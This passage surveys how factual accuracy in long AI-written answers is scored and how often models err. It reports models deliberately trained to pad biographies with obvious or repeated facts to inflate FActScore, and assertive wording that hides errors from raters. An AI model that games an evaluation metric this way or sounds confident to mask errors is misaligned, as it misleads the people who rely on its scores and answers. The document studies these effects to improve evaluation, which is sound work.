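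*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an important error changes existing scores. The researchers took 6,733 questions from six datasets and had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer each in a paragraph. GPT-4o then made two altered copies of every answer. In one it removed the most important piece of information, and in the other it made that information false, changing as little else as possible. When the question was which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the original answer said Apache, the "missing" copy dropped the opening sentence, and the "wrong" copy said Sioux. The researchers call the resulting set VITALERRORS.

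They also had GPT-4o label every claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, regardless of whether it was true. Their proposed scores, called VITAL, use only the vital claims. These are the results for questions with a single right answer:

| Score | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, all claims | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision, vital claims only | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
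| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Recall of vital facts | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

Ordinary precision drops only slightly, mostly because these answers had about 22 claims each, so one more error lowers it by about 4.5 points. Only four or five of the claims were vital, so a single error among them lowers precision on vital claims by more than 20 points. Removing the key fact barely changes precision and lowers only recall.

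The all-or-nothing score for vital claims best separates the wrong answers from the originals, but it also flags 45% of the originals. Some of those flags may be correct, since GPT-4o can get a question wrong without being told to. If they are mostly false alarms, the score is a poor way to find bad answers in practice. For example, if one answer in ten had a false key fact, only about 18% of the flagged answers would have one, at the rates in the table.

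Importance labels helped much less with open-ended requests, such as biographies. For these, a wrong key fact lowered ordinary precision from 83.6% to 78.8% and vital-only precision from 82.7% to 75.4%. No single fact is "the answer" in a biography, and GPT-4o labelled about 11 of 29 claims as vital. Long answers are often of this kind, which limits how useful the labels are for scoring them. GPT-4o also wrote, altered, labelled and judged the answers, and nobody has shown that the claims it labels vital are the ones readers need.

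Ignoring all other claims is a crude form of weighting. *MAD-Fact* (2025) gives a more general formula, in which each claim has a weight:

weighted precision = total weight of the true claims / total weight of all claims

If the dosage has a weight of 5 and the other 19 claims have a weight of 1, a wrong dosage reduces precision to 79%, and a wrong middle name reduces it to 96%. A weight of 5 is hard to justify, though. In an appendix, Wanner and colleagues try ranking the claims and lowering the weight in equal steps from top to bottom. They leave this out of their main scores because it assumes every claim matters more than the next one on the list, and they say it isn't clear where the weights should come from.

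Evaluators can weight omissions too. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) have a language model rate each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and again for importance to the topic. They rescale both ratings to 0–1 and add them, so a fact with the lowest rating on both has a weight of 0. For example, if the reason for Meitner's flight gets two 5s and her childhood notebook gets a 3 and a 2, their weights are 2 and 0.75. An answer that mentions only the notebook covers one of the two facts but only 27% of the total weight. Jafari and colleagues found that models tend to cover the few most important facts better than the full list, so unweighted recall can make an answer look less complete than it is for a reader who wants only the essentials.

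### Raising precision with obvious facts

A model that wrote the true claim "Biden is a human" ten times would have perfect precision. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, tested how far this weakness can be exploited. They trained copies of a small Mistral model to write biographies full of obvious facts, or to repeat the same easy facts in different words, and scored the results with FActScore, with and without their own filter, Core.

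| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |

GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% after the same training on obvious facts. With Core it scored 0.7%.

Core works between decomposition and checking. It gives every claim a weight for how informative it is, based on the probability that the claim is true of anyone at all:

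weight = −log(probability of the claim, given only facts such as "this is a person")

With natural logarithms, a claim that is 99% likely to be true of any person has a weight of 0.01, and a claim that is 1% likely has a weight of 4.6. Core then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim follows from another. For example, it drops "Collins was a pilot" if the set already includes "Collins was the command module pilot of Apollo 11". It also drops claims that follow from the list of obvious facts, and the verifier checks only the remaining claims.

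The filter relies on other language models to judge whether one claim follows from another, and it can also change the scores of honest answers. Scores for ordinary answers to medical questions fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Precision scores computed with Core are therefore not comparable to those computed without it.

Models also pad their answers without being deliberately trained to. When Amatya and colleagues asked one of their models for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it replied that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. VeriScore marked claims such as "Garden designers consider the climate when designing gardens" as supported. VeriScore also counted "was a community leader" twice in another biography.

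Amatya and colleagues then used a language model to filter out claims that didn't address the question. For models that wrote long answers, precision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on other questions. The real effect is probably smaller, because the filter often removed claims it should have kept. Where two human annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

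### True claims that add up to a false account

An answer can also be misleading as a whole even when every claim in it is true and relevant. Asked about Dick Hanley, a Llama model merged two men of that name, writing that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a man known for American football. The biography scored 100% on FActScore because Wikipedia supports each claim on one man's page or the other's.

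In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia. They gave models passages about these people and asked for a biography. Their score, D-FActScore, groups the claims a reader would take to be about the same person, matches each group to a single Wikipedia page, and checks the group's claims against that page only.

Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models. Llama-13b scored 94.8% on FActScore and 78.4% on D-FActScore. Tulu, another open model, scored 91.9% and 83.2%, which put it behind Llama on FActScore but ahead on D-FActScore. ChatGPT's scores were closer together, at 98.3% and 92.1%, mostly because it wrote separate biographies for separate people. An automated version of D-FActScore ranked the models in the same order as the annotators but scored them too high, with Llama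 at 86.4% instead of 78.4%.

A text can also mislead by changing the order of events that all took place. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If a text puts the outing with John first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

Zheng and colleagues built a test called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. The model then rewrote the events in their new order as a smooth story. Each evaluator had to score the accurate summary higher than the shuffled one, with the source text available for comparison. The measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accurate text scores higher than a randomly chosen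 misleading one, which would be 50% for an evaluator that guessed.

FActScore reached 50.5%, no better than guessing. GPT-4o-mini reached 64.2% when it judged the whole text, so splitting the text into claims had removed the information needed to detect the problem.

Zheng and colleagues' own program, DoveScore, splits claims into events and descriptions and checks both against the source. It then compares the order of the supported events with their order in the source, and multiplies the share of supported events by the share of event pairs in the right order. If all five events in an answer are supported but two of their ten pairs are reversed, the events score 0.8 instead of 1.

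DoveScore scored 65.3%, far above FActScore but only one point above the whole-text judge. On the hardest texts, where only 5–15% of the pairs were out of order, it scored 57.9%. Newer models may well do better, but an evaluator who uses a claim-based score should also have someone read the full answer to check for people mixed up with one another and events in the wrong order.

### Which figures to report together

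An evaluator who scores a set of answers should report at least the following:

- the average number of claims per answer, with contradicted claims and claims without enough evidence counted separately;
- precision, with a note on how it was averaged and what happened to answers without claims;
- the share of answers with at least one false claim, and the share with a false claim about something vital;
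- recall against a list of reference facts or, if there is no list, F1@K at two or three values of K chosen before the test;
- the share of questions that the model declined to answer;
- the source of evidence, and how often people agreed with the verifier on a sample of both accepted and rejected claims.

The source of evidence can matter more than the choice of model. When Amatya and colleagues checked the untrained model's biographies against each person's Wikipedia page instead of the web, precision dropped from 35% to 14%. They also compared VeriScore's verdicts with those of two annotators. On claims where the annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct in 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. When a verifier wrongly rejects claims this often, an answer that fails the all-or-nothing test because of one rejected claim needs to be rechecked before anyone calls it wrong.

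## How many errors long answers contain and where they fall

In tests based on ordinary conversations in late 2025, a leading OpenAI model made a factual error in about 1% of its claims. On a set of hard questions from the same year, human checkers found no support for about 40% of the claims that several leading models made. Much of this gap comes from the difference in questions, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the models were asked.

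### Published rates

OpenAI has measured both kinds of error rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from December 2025. For OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company chose prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a language model with web access look for factual errors in the answers. Aigazine, a website that covers AI, gives the results alongside those for two earlier models:

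| Model | Claims with a factual error | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The second column covers only major errors, so the two columns don't measure quite the same thing. Suppose 0.8% of claims were wrong, errors fell independently, and every error counted. Then 5.8% of responses would contain an error if each made about seven claims, and 18% would if each made 25. ChatGPT's answers often contain more than seven claims, so the 5.8% probably leaves out many responses with minor errors. Errors may also be concentrated in a few bad responses.

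When error rates are this low, the grading model's own mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged one true claim in 200, that would add half a percentage point to the measured error rate, which is more than half of GPT-5.2 Thinking's 0.8%. Any errors it missed would make the measured rate too low.

With web browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five fields, including law, finance and current events. OpenAI describes the model's overall results as on par with or slightly better than its predecessors', while Aigazine reports a 30 to 40% drop in hallucinations. Both descriptions are defensible, because the fall from 1.5% to 0.8% cuts the rate by nearly half but means seven fewer errors per 1,000 claims.

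OpenAI's 2026 reports use harder prompts, so their rates are not comparable with these. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, covers three sets: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. On all three, GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT. The improvement on the flagged conversations may partly reflect chance, because some of the earlier errors would not recur even if the same model answered again. The other two sets don't have this problem, since OpenAI did not assemble them from flagged errors, and they showed a similar improvement.

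To test GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI again used conversations that users had flagged. It checked whether each new answer contained any error and whether the answer repeated the error the user had reported. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. OpenAI warns that it expects error rates on such conversations to be much higher than in normal use.

The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists an "internal hallucination benchmark", on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. It doesn't explain whether these are percentages of claims or of answers. Each score is the model's best at any level of reasoning effort, so people who use other settings may see more errors.

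Both figures changed around the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's rate fell from 4.2% to 2% and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%, before both returned to their original values. OpenAI told Forlini that most of its evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact set-up. A variation of that size is nearly as large as Astra's 4.2% rate. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card gives hardly any details of the test and omits even the number of test items.

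OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Developers who tried it complained of more hallucinations, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. These complaints are a reason to test the model but don't provide an error rate.

Some of the figures for Anthropic's models come from short questions with one right answer. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives 70.2% correct on SimpleQA Verified and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience, which covers 42 fields. On ECLeKTic, a test in 12 languages built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, 12.1% of the model's answers were incorrect, the lowest share of any model compared.

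These scores don't translate into an error rate for long answers. A model that answers 70% of the questions correctly may have declined to answer some of the others. The test makers also deliberately chose difficult facts, whereas a model writing a biography can mostly choose which facts to include.

### How much depends on the questions

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *FACTORY* how much the same models' accuracy varies with the questions. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two existing question sets and their own new set, FACTORY. With every question, they gave each model 20 relevant passages from a large text collection and told it to include as many specific details as possible. For each model and question set, human checkers took 100 random sentences from the answers and searched the web for evidence on every claim.

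| Questions | Typical factual precision |
|---|---|
| LongFact | over 90% |
| FactBench, hard part | about 85% |
| FACTORY, all questions | about 75% |
| FACTORY, hard part | about 60% |

LongFact includes requests such as an overview of the International Monetary Fund, which a model can answer by repeating the start of a Wikipedia article. A typical FACTORY question is about the challenges Benni McCarthy faced in his first seasons as head coach of the football club Cape Town City, and the team's results in league and cup competitions. The answers were about equally long on all the sets, so length does not explain the differences.

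The 40% of claims that failed on the hard questions may include "inconclusive" ones as well as false ones, since both count against precision. Chen and colleagues also chose difficult questions. They first kept only those on which Llama models scored below 60% on VeriScore, then took as the hard part 421 questions on which Claude and GPT models scored around 50%. The precision of about 60% is therefore partly a result of this selection, and is weak evidence of how often models are wrong in everyday use.

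Poor questions can also lower precision. One LongFact question is about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494, almost three centuries before the United States existed. Others are about people too obscure for anyone to check, or call for an opinion. About 16% of the hard FactBench questions contain words such as "best" or "top", which invite answers that no search can confirm. Human annotators removed or rewrote questions like these for FACTORY.

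To find out why FACTORY is hard, Chen and colleagues took 100 of its hard questions and replaced each with general questions about the people, places and organisations it mentioned. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this time working without the retrieved passages, answered these more accurately than the original questions, but still less accurately than is usual on the older sets. The models therefore seem to lack some basic knowledge, and they make further mistakes when a question requires them to combine specific facts.

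### What happens when the same model writes more

Earlier studies disagreed about whether longer answers are less accurate. Zhao and colleagues tested this by changing only the length. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, in about 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words. They checked the answers with BAFE, their own verifier.

The precision of the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. These drops look small, but the longer answers also contain far more claims. The following table assumes 12 claims per 100 words:

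| | Biographies | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims at 100 words | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Unsupported claims at 500 words | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| Average number of errors at 100 words | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Average number of errors at 500 words | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Unsupported share of the added claims | 10.5% | 3.4% |

A biography five times as long contains more than eight times as many errors. The last row compares the 48 extra claims with the extra errors. For biographies, errors rise from 0.7 to 5.7, so about five of the added claims, or roughly one in ten, are unsupported, which is nearly twice the rate in the short version. If errors occurred independently of one another, about half of the 100-word biographies and almost all of the 500-word ones would contain at least one.

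The assumption of 12 claims affects the number of errors but not the last row, as long as short and long answers have the same number of claims per word. The Meitner biography has about 21 claims per 100 words. At that density, a 100-word biography would average 1.2 errors and a 500-word one about 10, but the added claims would still be wrong 10.5% of the time.

When a biography grows from 100 to 200 words, about 10% of the added claims are unsupported, a higher rate than in a 100-word biography. The rate rises only slightly, to 10.6%, for claims added between 200 and 500 words.

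This calculation treats a long answer as a short one with extra claims at the end, but a model writes a new text each time. GPT-4o wrote in a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru that he became Chief Justice of the High Court of Andhra Pradesh in February 2010. In a 200-word biography, it wrongly gave the year as 2009.

BAFE's mistakes also add uncertainty. It had disagreed with the student annotators on about 11% of claims, more than the 9.5% it marked as unsupported in the long biographies. The comparison still holds if BAFE makes similar mistakes at every length. But longer answers probably include more obscure details, for which a single search is less likely to find evidence, so some of the drop in precision may come from true claims that BAFE couldn't confirm.

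### Three explanations for the drop

Zhao and colleagues tested three possible reasons for the decline in accuracy in biographies. The first was error propagation, in which an early mistake leads to more mistakes later. The second was long context, in which a model might make more factual errors as the text it has already written gets longer. The third was facts exhaustion, in which the model uses up the facts it has learned well and continues with details it has learned less well.

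To test for error propagation, they turned each biography into a row of numbers, with 0 for a supported claim and 1 for an unsupported one. They then calculated the correlation between values that are k places apart:

r(k) = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

Here xₜ is the value for claim number t, and x̄ is the share of unsupported claims in that biography. If errors led to further errors, they would tend to come in groups and r(k) would be positive. r(k) was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims (k = 1, or "lag 1") and close to zero for claims further apart.

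A correlation of 0.1 is weak but not negligible. If 9.5% of claims are unsupported overall, it means an error has about a 19% chance of occurring right after another error and a 9% chance right after a supported claim. This may not show that one error causes the next. Neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence, so a single mistake can make both wrong.

Because the formula subtracts each biography's own average, it doesn't measure differences between biographies. If GPT-4o wrote flawless biographies of famous people and poor ones of obscure people, r(k) could still be close to zero. The share of biographies with at least one error would then be lower than the estimates above, which assume that all biographies are equally error-prone.

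The second test of error propagation planted an error. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each biography, changed a detail and had GPT-4o write the rest. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. They compared the results with biographies that continued from the original sentence:

| | Precision of first sentence | Precision of second sentence | Precision of everything after the first sentence |
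|---|---|---|---|
| Original first sentence | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Altered first sentence | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The planted errors lowered the precision of the first sentence by 14 points but had almost no effect on the rest. The later text became slightly more accurate, perhaps because it was shorter, averaging 58.6 claims instead of 60.4. But a wrong birth date affects little else in a biography, so this test doesn't show what happens after a more basic mistake, such as mixing up two people with the same name.

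Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of long context and found that writing more beforehand made practically no difference to precision. They asked for two sections in one answer. The first covered a person's early life or personal life and ranged from 100 to 500 words. The second, the only one they checked, always covered the person's career in 200 words. As the early-life section grew from 100 to about 400 words, the precision of the career section went from 92.5% to 92.3%. When the first section covered personal life instead, precision rose from 92.5% to 92.8%.

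The test of facts exhaustion varied the number of topics while keeping the total length constant. GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on one part of a person's life or 200 words on each of two parts. The researchers combined the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics in equal amounts.

| Topics | 400 words on one topic | 200 words on each of two topics |
|---|---|---|
| Early life and career | 86.0% | 88.3% |
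| Early life and personal life | 82.5% | 85.4% |

Precision was two to three points higher when the model could move on to a second topic. In some examples, longer biographies also contained more filler and speculation. Both findings fit the idea that the model runs out of well-known facts. The evidence is indirect, because nobody outside OpenAI can inspect which facts GPT-4o has learned, but it supports this explanation better than the other two.

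Narrow requests for a lot of detail produced the worst results. GPT-4o reached 90.5% precision in 500-word biographies, but when it had to write 400 words about a single part of someone's life, between 14% and 18% of its claims were unsupported. A long answer about one aspect of a subject may therefore need more checking than an equally long overview.

### Late claims and obscure claims

A reviewer who checks only the opening of a biography like these will miss nearly all the errors. After the first sentence, each biography contained about 60 claims on average, of which 9.2%, or 5.6 per biography, were unsupported. A first sentence with five claims would contain about 0.15 errors.

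In 2023, Min and colleagues found that later parts of biographies contained more errors, and that models made more mistakes about lesser-known people. They suggested that models usually begin with facts such as nationality and profession, which appear often in their training data. They also suspected error propagation, in which earlier errors lead to later ones, but Zhao and colleagues' tests make this less likely to be the main cause.

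If obscurity matters more than position, errors should be more common wherever the model writes about little-known details, in the middle or at the end. The career sections suggest this, because they were just as accurate after several hundred words of other text as after 100. In an answer with several sections, the last one may begin with well-known facts again. A reviewer with little time should probably start with minor dates, names and numbers from anywhere after the opening.

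Summaries may follow a different pattern. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) cites work by Yang and colleagues from the same year, which found that hallucinations in summaries of long documents are more common near the end. A lack of remembered facts is unlikely to be the cause, because the document contains all the facts the summary needs.

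### The same fact asked alone and in a longer question

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues tested whether a model that answers a factual question correctly by itself will also get that fact right in a longer answer. They took 600 Wikipedia articles, half from the most viewed and half from the least viewed, and used a language model to write five factual questions about each. Sixteen models answered each question separately and then answered a longer question that combined all five. Another language model graded the answers against the correct ones, and its grades matched a human annotator's more than 90% of the time.

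Most models got 30 to 50% of the facts right, both in long answers and in answers to separate short questions. All but the two smallest did better on the short questions. For roughly a quarter of the facts, a model was right in one format and wrong in the other, and the short answer was usually the correct one. A mistake in a long answer therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

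The other three quarters include the facts that a model got wrong in both its short and its long answer, and these outnumbered the facts it got right in both. The two wrong answers could differ. In one example, the correct dates were 264 to 241 BCE, but the short answer gave "264 to 243 BCE" and the long one gave "264 to 241 AD".

In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suspect that handling several requests at once makes it harder for the model to recall each fact. But the model that wrote the questions may also have put better-known facts first, since Wikipedia articles usually begin with them. Asking the same five questions in random order would help separate the two effects.

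Correct and incorrect facts also came in runs. After four correct facts in a row, a model got the next one right 57% of the time, compared with about 30% when the previous fact was wrong. After three wrong facts in a row, it was right only 24% of the time. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues take this as a sign that errors lead to further errors. Earlier work described this as "snowballing", in which a model defends a false claim with more false claims.

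The result of the five-question test seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found almost no connection between errors more than one claim apart. The difference may come from how the two groups calculated their results. Zhao and colleagues subtracted each biography's own error rate, which removes the effect of easy and hard subjects. In the five-question test, four correct facts in a row may mean that the model knows the topic well and would probably get the fifth right too. The models in that test were also much smaller than GPT-4o, with 1 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training).

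### Errors in short answers

Asking for a shorter answer reduces the number of claims that can be wrong, but it can also cause errors if it leaves no room to express doubt. OpenAI observed this when it asked GPT-5.2 Thinking questions about images that had been removed. The model invented answers more often than its predecessors, partly because some prompts had strict requirements such as "Only output an integer". A model that follows this instruction cannot say that the image is missing, so it has to make up a number.

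OpenAI doesn't report how many of the invented answers such instructions caused, and a missing image is unusual. A request for a 100-word biography still leaves room to mention that a date is uncertain, and in Zhao and colleagues' experiment the shortest biographies were the most accurate. The risk is probably greatest when someone demands only a number, a name or a "yes or no". Letting the model answer "unknown" avoids this problem and adds little length.

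### Where errors fall in current models

The evidence on where errors fall comes from older or smaller models. Min and colleagues tested models from 2023, Zhao and colleagues used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used small open models. OpenAI's reports on its newer models give error rates for whole answers and for individual claims but don't show whether the errors come early or late.

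Models that search the web could make errors in different places. If they can look up obscure details, they may not run out of reliable facts as a biography gets longer. They could instead make more mistakes where a source is wrong or where they misread it, which could happen anywhere in an answer. The results on FACTORY show that models still have difficulty with rare facts when given relevant passages, but the models tested are from 2024 and 2025, and Chen and colleagues did not compare early and late claims. Repeating Zhao and colleagues' length experiment with a current model, with and without web search, would show whether the opening is still the most reliable part.

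## How length, detail and confident tone raise an overall rating

GPT-4o's 500-word biographies contained about eight times as many errors as its 100-word ones, yet raters tend to give longer answers higher scores. They also tend to favour answers that sound confident. A longer or more confident answer sometimes deserves its higher rating, because it may explain more or come from a model that is reliable on the subject. Many of the studies that found these preferences cannot show how much of the preference is deserved.

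### How much a factual error costs

Hosking and colleagues tested how well overall scores reflect different kinds of faults. They collected 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) from human writers and four models from 2023. One group of crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each text had any of ten faults, such as refusing a reasonable request, repeating itself or stating something false.

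The separation matters because looking for errors changes how people score. The people who marked faults gave overall scores that followed those faults more closely than the scores from people who had never seen the list.

Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts the score from the faults:

predicted score = a − w₁ × (refusal) − w₂ × (factual error) − …

Each fault counts as 1 if the text has it and 0 if not, so each weight w is the number of points that the fault takes off the rating. Refusals had the largest weight. Factual errors and inconsistencies with the request, such as a summary that changes a detail of the news article, had much smaller weights. Four faults had zero weight, but they were the rarest, so this is weak evidence about whether raters mind them.

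Factual errors may have a small weight because the scorers missed them, because they noticed them but didn't care much, or because the people who marked the faults made mistakes. If some of the texts marked as false were true and some of the others contained errors, the regression would underestimate how much a real error lowers the rating. The markers agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), so marking mistakes probably explain part of the difference in weight.

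To check whether raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced an answer with one that the same model had written for a different request. For example, a request for a summary of a news article might be paired with a recipe for sloe gin. The recipe is irrelevant, but its facts are no less accurate, and raters had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters were paying attention, since they rated the mismatched answer below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. But they also marked mismatched answers more often as factually wrong and as self-contradictory.

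Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression first and that it influences how they judge each fault. If so, raters' opinion of the whole answer can still affect the result when they are asked to mark factual errors separately. The test only shows that a bad impression makes facts look worse. It would take a different experiment to find out whether a good impression makes false statements look true.

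### Confident wording

For that experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions about style. One told the model to write as if it were very knowledgeable, and another to write cautiously, as if it didn't know the topic. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of them. These are the shares of answers with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

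| Style | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers and the researchers ranked the three styles in opposite orders by how often the answers contained errors. If every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they found a little over half of the cautious answers that contained errors, about a fifth of the normal ones and less than a tenth of the assertive ones.

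The researchers' figures are rough. Hosking and colleagues spread their 300 checks over five styles (the other two used simple and complex language), which leaves about 60 answers each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers. They also took the majority verdict of several crowdworkers on each answer, so an error that only one person noticed would usually not be counted. Still, the gap between the two columns is large for normal and assertive answers. Crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay figures imply that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of answers, and they had to look for several kinds of fault in each.

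A third group rated how assertive each answer was, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This doesn't show that assertive wording caused the higher scores, since a good answer may also come across as more assertive. The hidden instructions are better evidence because they changed the style on purpose. Cautious answers got the lowest scores, and assertive ones scored slightly higher than normal ones. But the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters dislike refusals more than anything else, so refusals may partly explain the low scores.

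In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people a model's answers to exam or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The main experiment, with 179 of these people, used nine versions of each response. The answer stayed the same, but the model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Each participant saw only one version of any response.

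People were more confident in answers that were worded more confidently, which is reasonable if such answers are more likely to be right. The probabilities a model assigns internally to its answers, which users don't normally see, were fairly informative. When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model had given the right one a higher probability about 75 to 78% of the time. People who read the model's ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one only 59 to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

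When Steyvers and colleagues kept only cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Confident wording is therefore useful when the model uses it mostly for answers that are likely to be right. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, how confident the wording was depended on a hidden instruction, so raters couldn't use it to judge the facts.

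### More words for the same answer

The same experiment measured the effect of length. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. People trusted an answer more with a short explanation than with none, and still more with a long one, whether or not the answer was right. But long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People were more confident in the right answer than in the wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that may be due to chance.

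Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, and Steyvers and colleagues told those who judged trivia answers not to look anything up. On the exam questions, participants could replace the model's answer with their own. Their replacements were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Someone who knows the subject or can search for the facts might use the extra detail to find mistakes.

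In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) compared the effect of length with the effect of errors. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in about 100 words and in about 50, with and without deliberate errors, and corrected by hand any answers that didn't follow the instructions. The major errors were not subtle. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute-playing.

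They turned the judges' choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. The difference between two ratings gives an expected result:

expected share of wins for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

The table applies this formula to their ratings. A tie counts as half a win.

| Comparison | Crowdworkers | Expert annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Correct long answer against correct short answer | 67% | 68% |
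| Correct long answer against long answer with major errors | 59% | 83% |
| Long answer with major errors against correct short answer | 58% | 31% |

Crowdworkers and experts preferred the longer of two correct answers by about the same margin, but they weighed errors differently. Among crowdworkers, about three major errors lowered an answer's rating less than halving its length did, so they preferred the long answer full of errors to the short correct one. The experts preferred the short correct answer.

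"Experts" here are people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and they may not know the topic. Their figures come from only 200 comparisons (the crowdworkers' come from over 5,000), so the match between 67% and 68% could be a coincidence.

Wu and Aji then asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. This made GPT-4, which they also used as a judge, better at ranking answers by accuracy, but it hardly helped the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' accuracy ratings were 963 for short answers without errors and 955 for short answers with several major errors, so their preference between the two was close to chance. A separate accuracy question doesn't help much if the people answering it don't check the facts.

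### When readers can test the answer

Programmers can run code to see whether it works, so they are more likely to notice a mistake than someone reading a biography. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, gave ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information 52% of the time and were wordier than necessary 77% of the time. The researchers used the free 2023 version, based on GPT-3.5, so the error rate is only of historical interest.

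Twelve programmers then compared some of these ChatGPT answers with human ones. They could search the web and run code, and all of them tested at least part of an answer. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated human answers 4.4 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 3.2 for ChatGPT's. They still failed to recognise that a ChatGPT answer was wrong 39% of the time. Seven of the twelve said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and complete, readable solutions had made them believe a wrong answer.

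Kabir and colleagues also report that 77% of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred were wrong. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the ChatGPT answers they compared were wrong. If three quarters were, random choices would produce almost the same figure. The study included only 56 pairs of ratings, so none of these percentages is precise. But the participants' preference for the human answers suggests that a polished style helps less when readers can test the content and see a more accurate alternative.

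### How much of the gain from preference training was length

A preference for longer answers can also affect the models that companies train on such ratings. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from this training came from longer answers. They trained small Llama models on three sets of preferences: one from human raters (WebGPT), one from votes on Stack Exchange (the network that includes Stack Overflow), and one from a program that labelled answers (RLCD).

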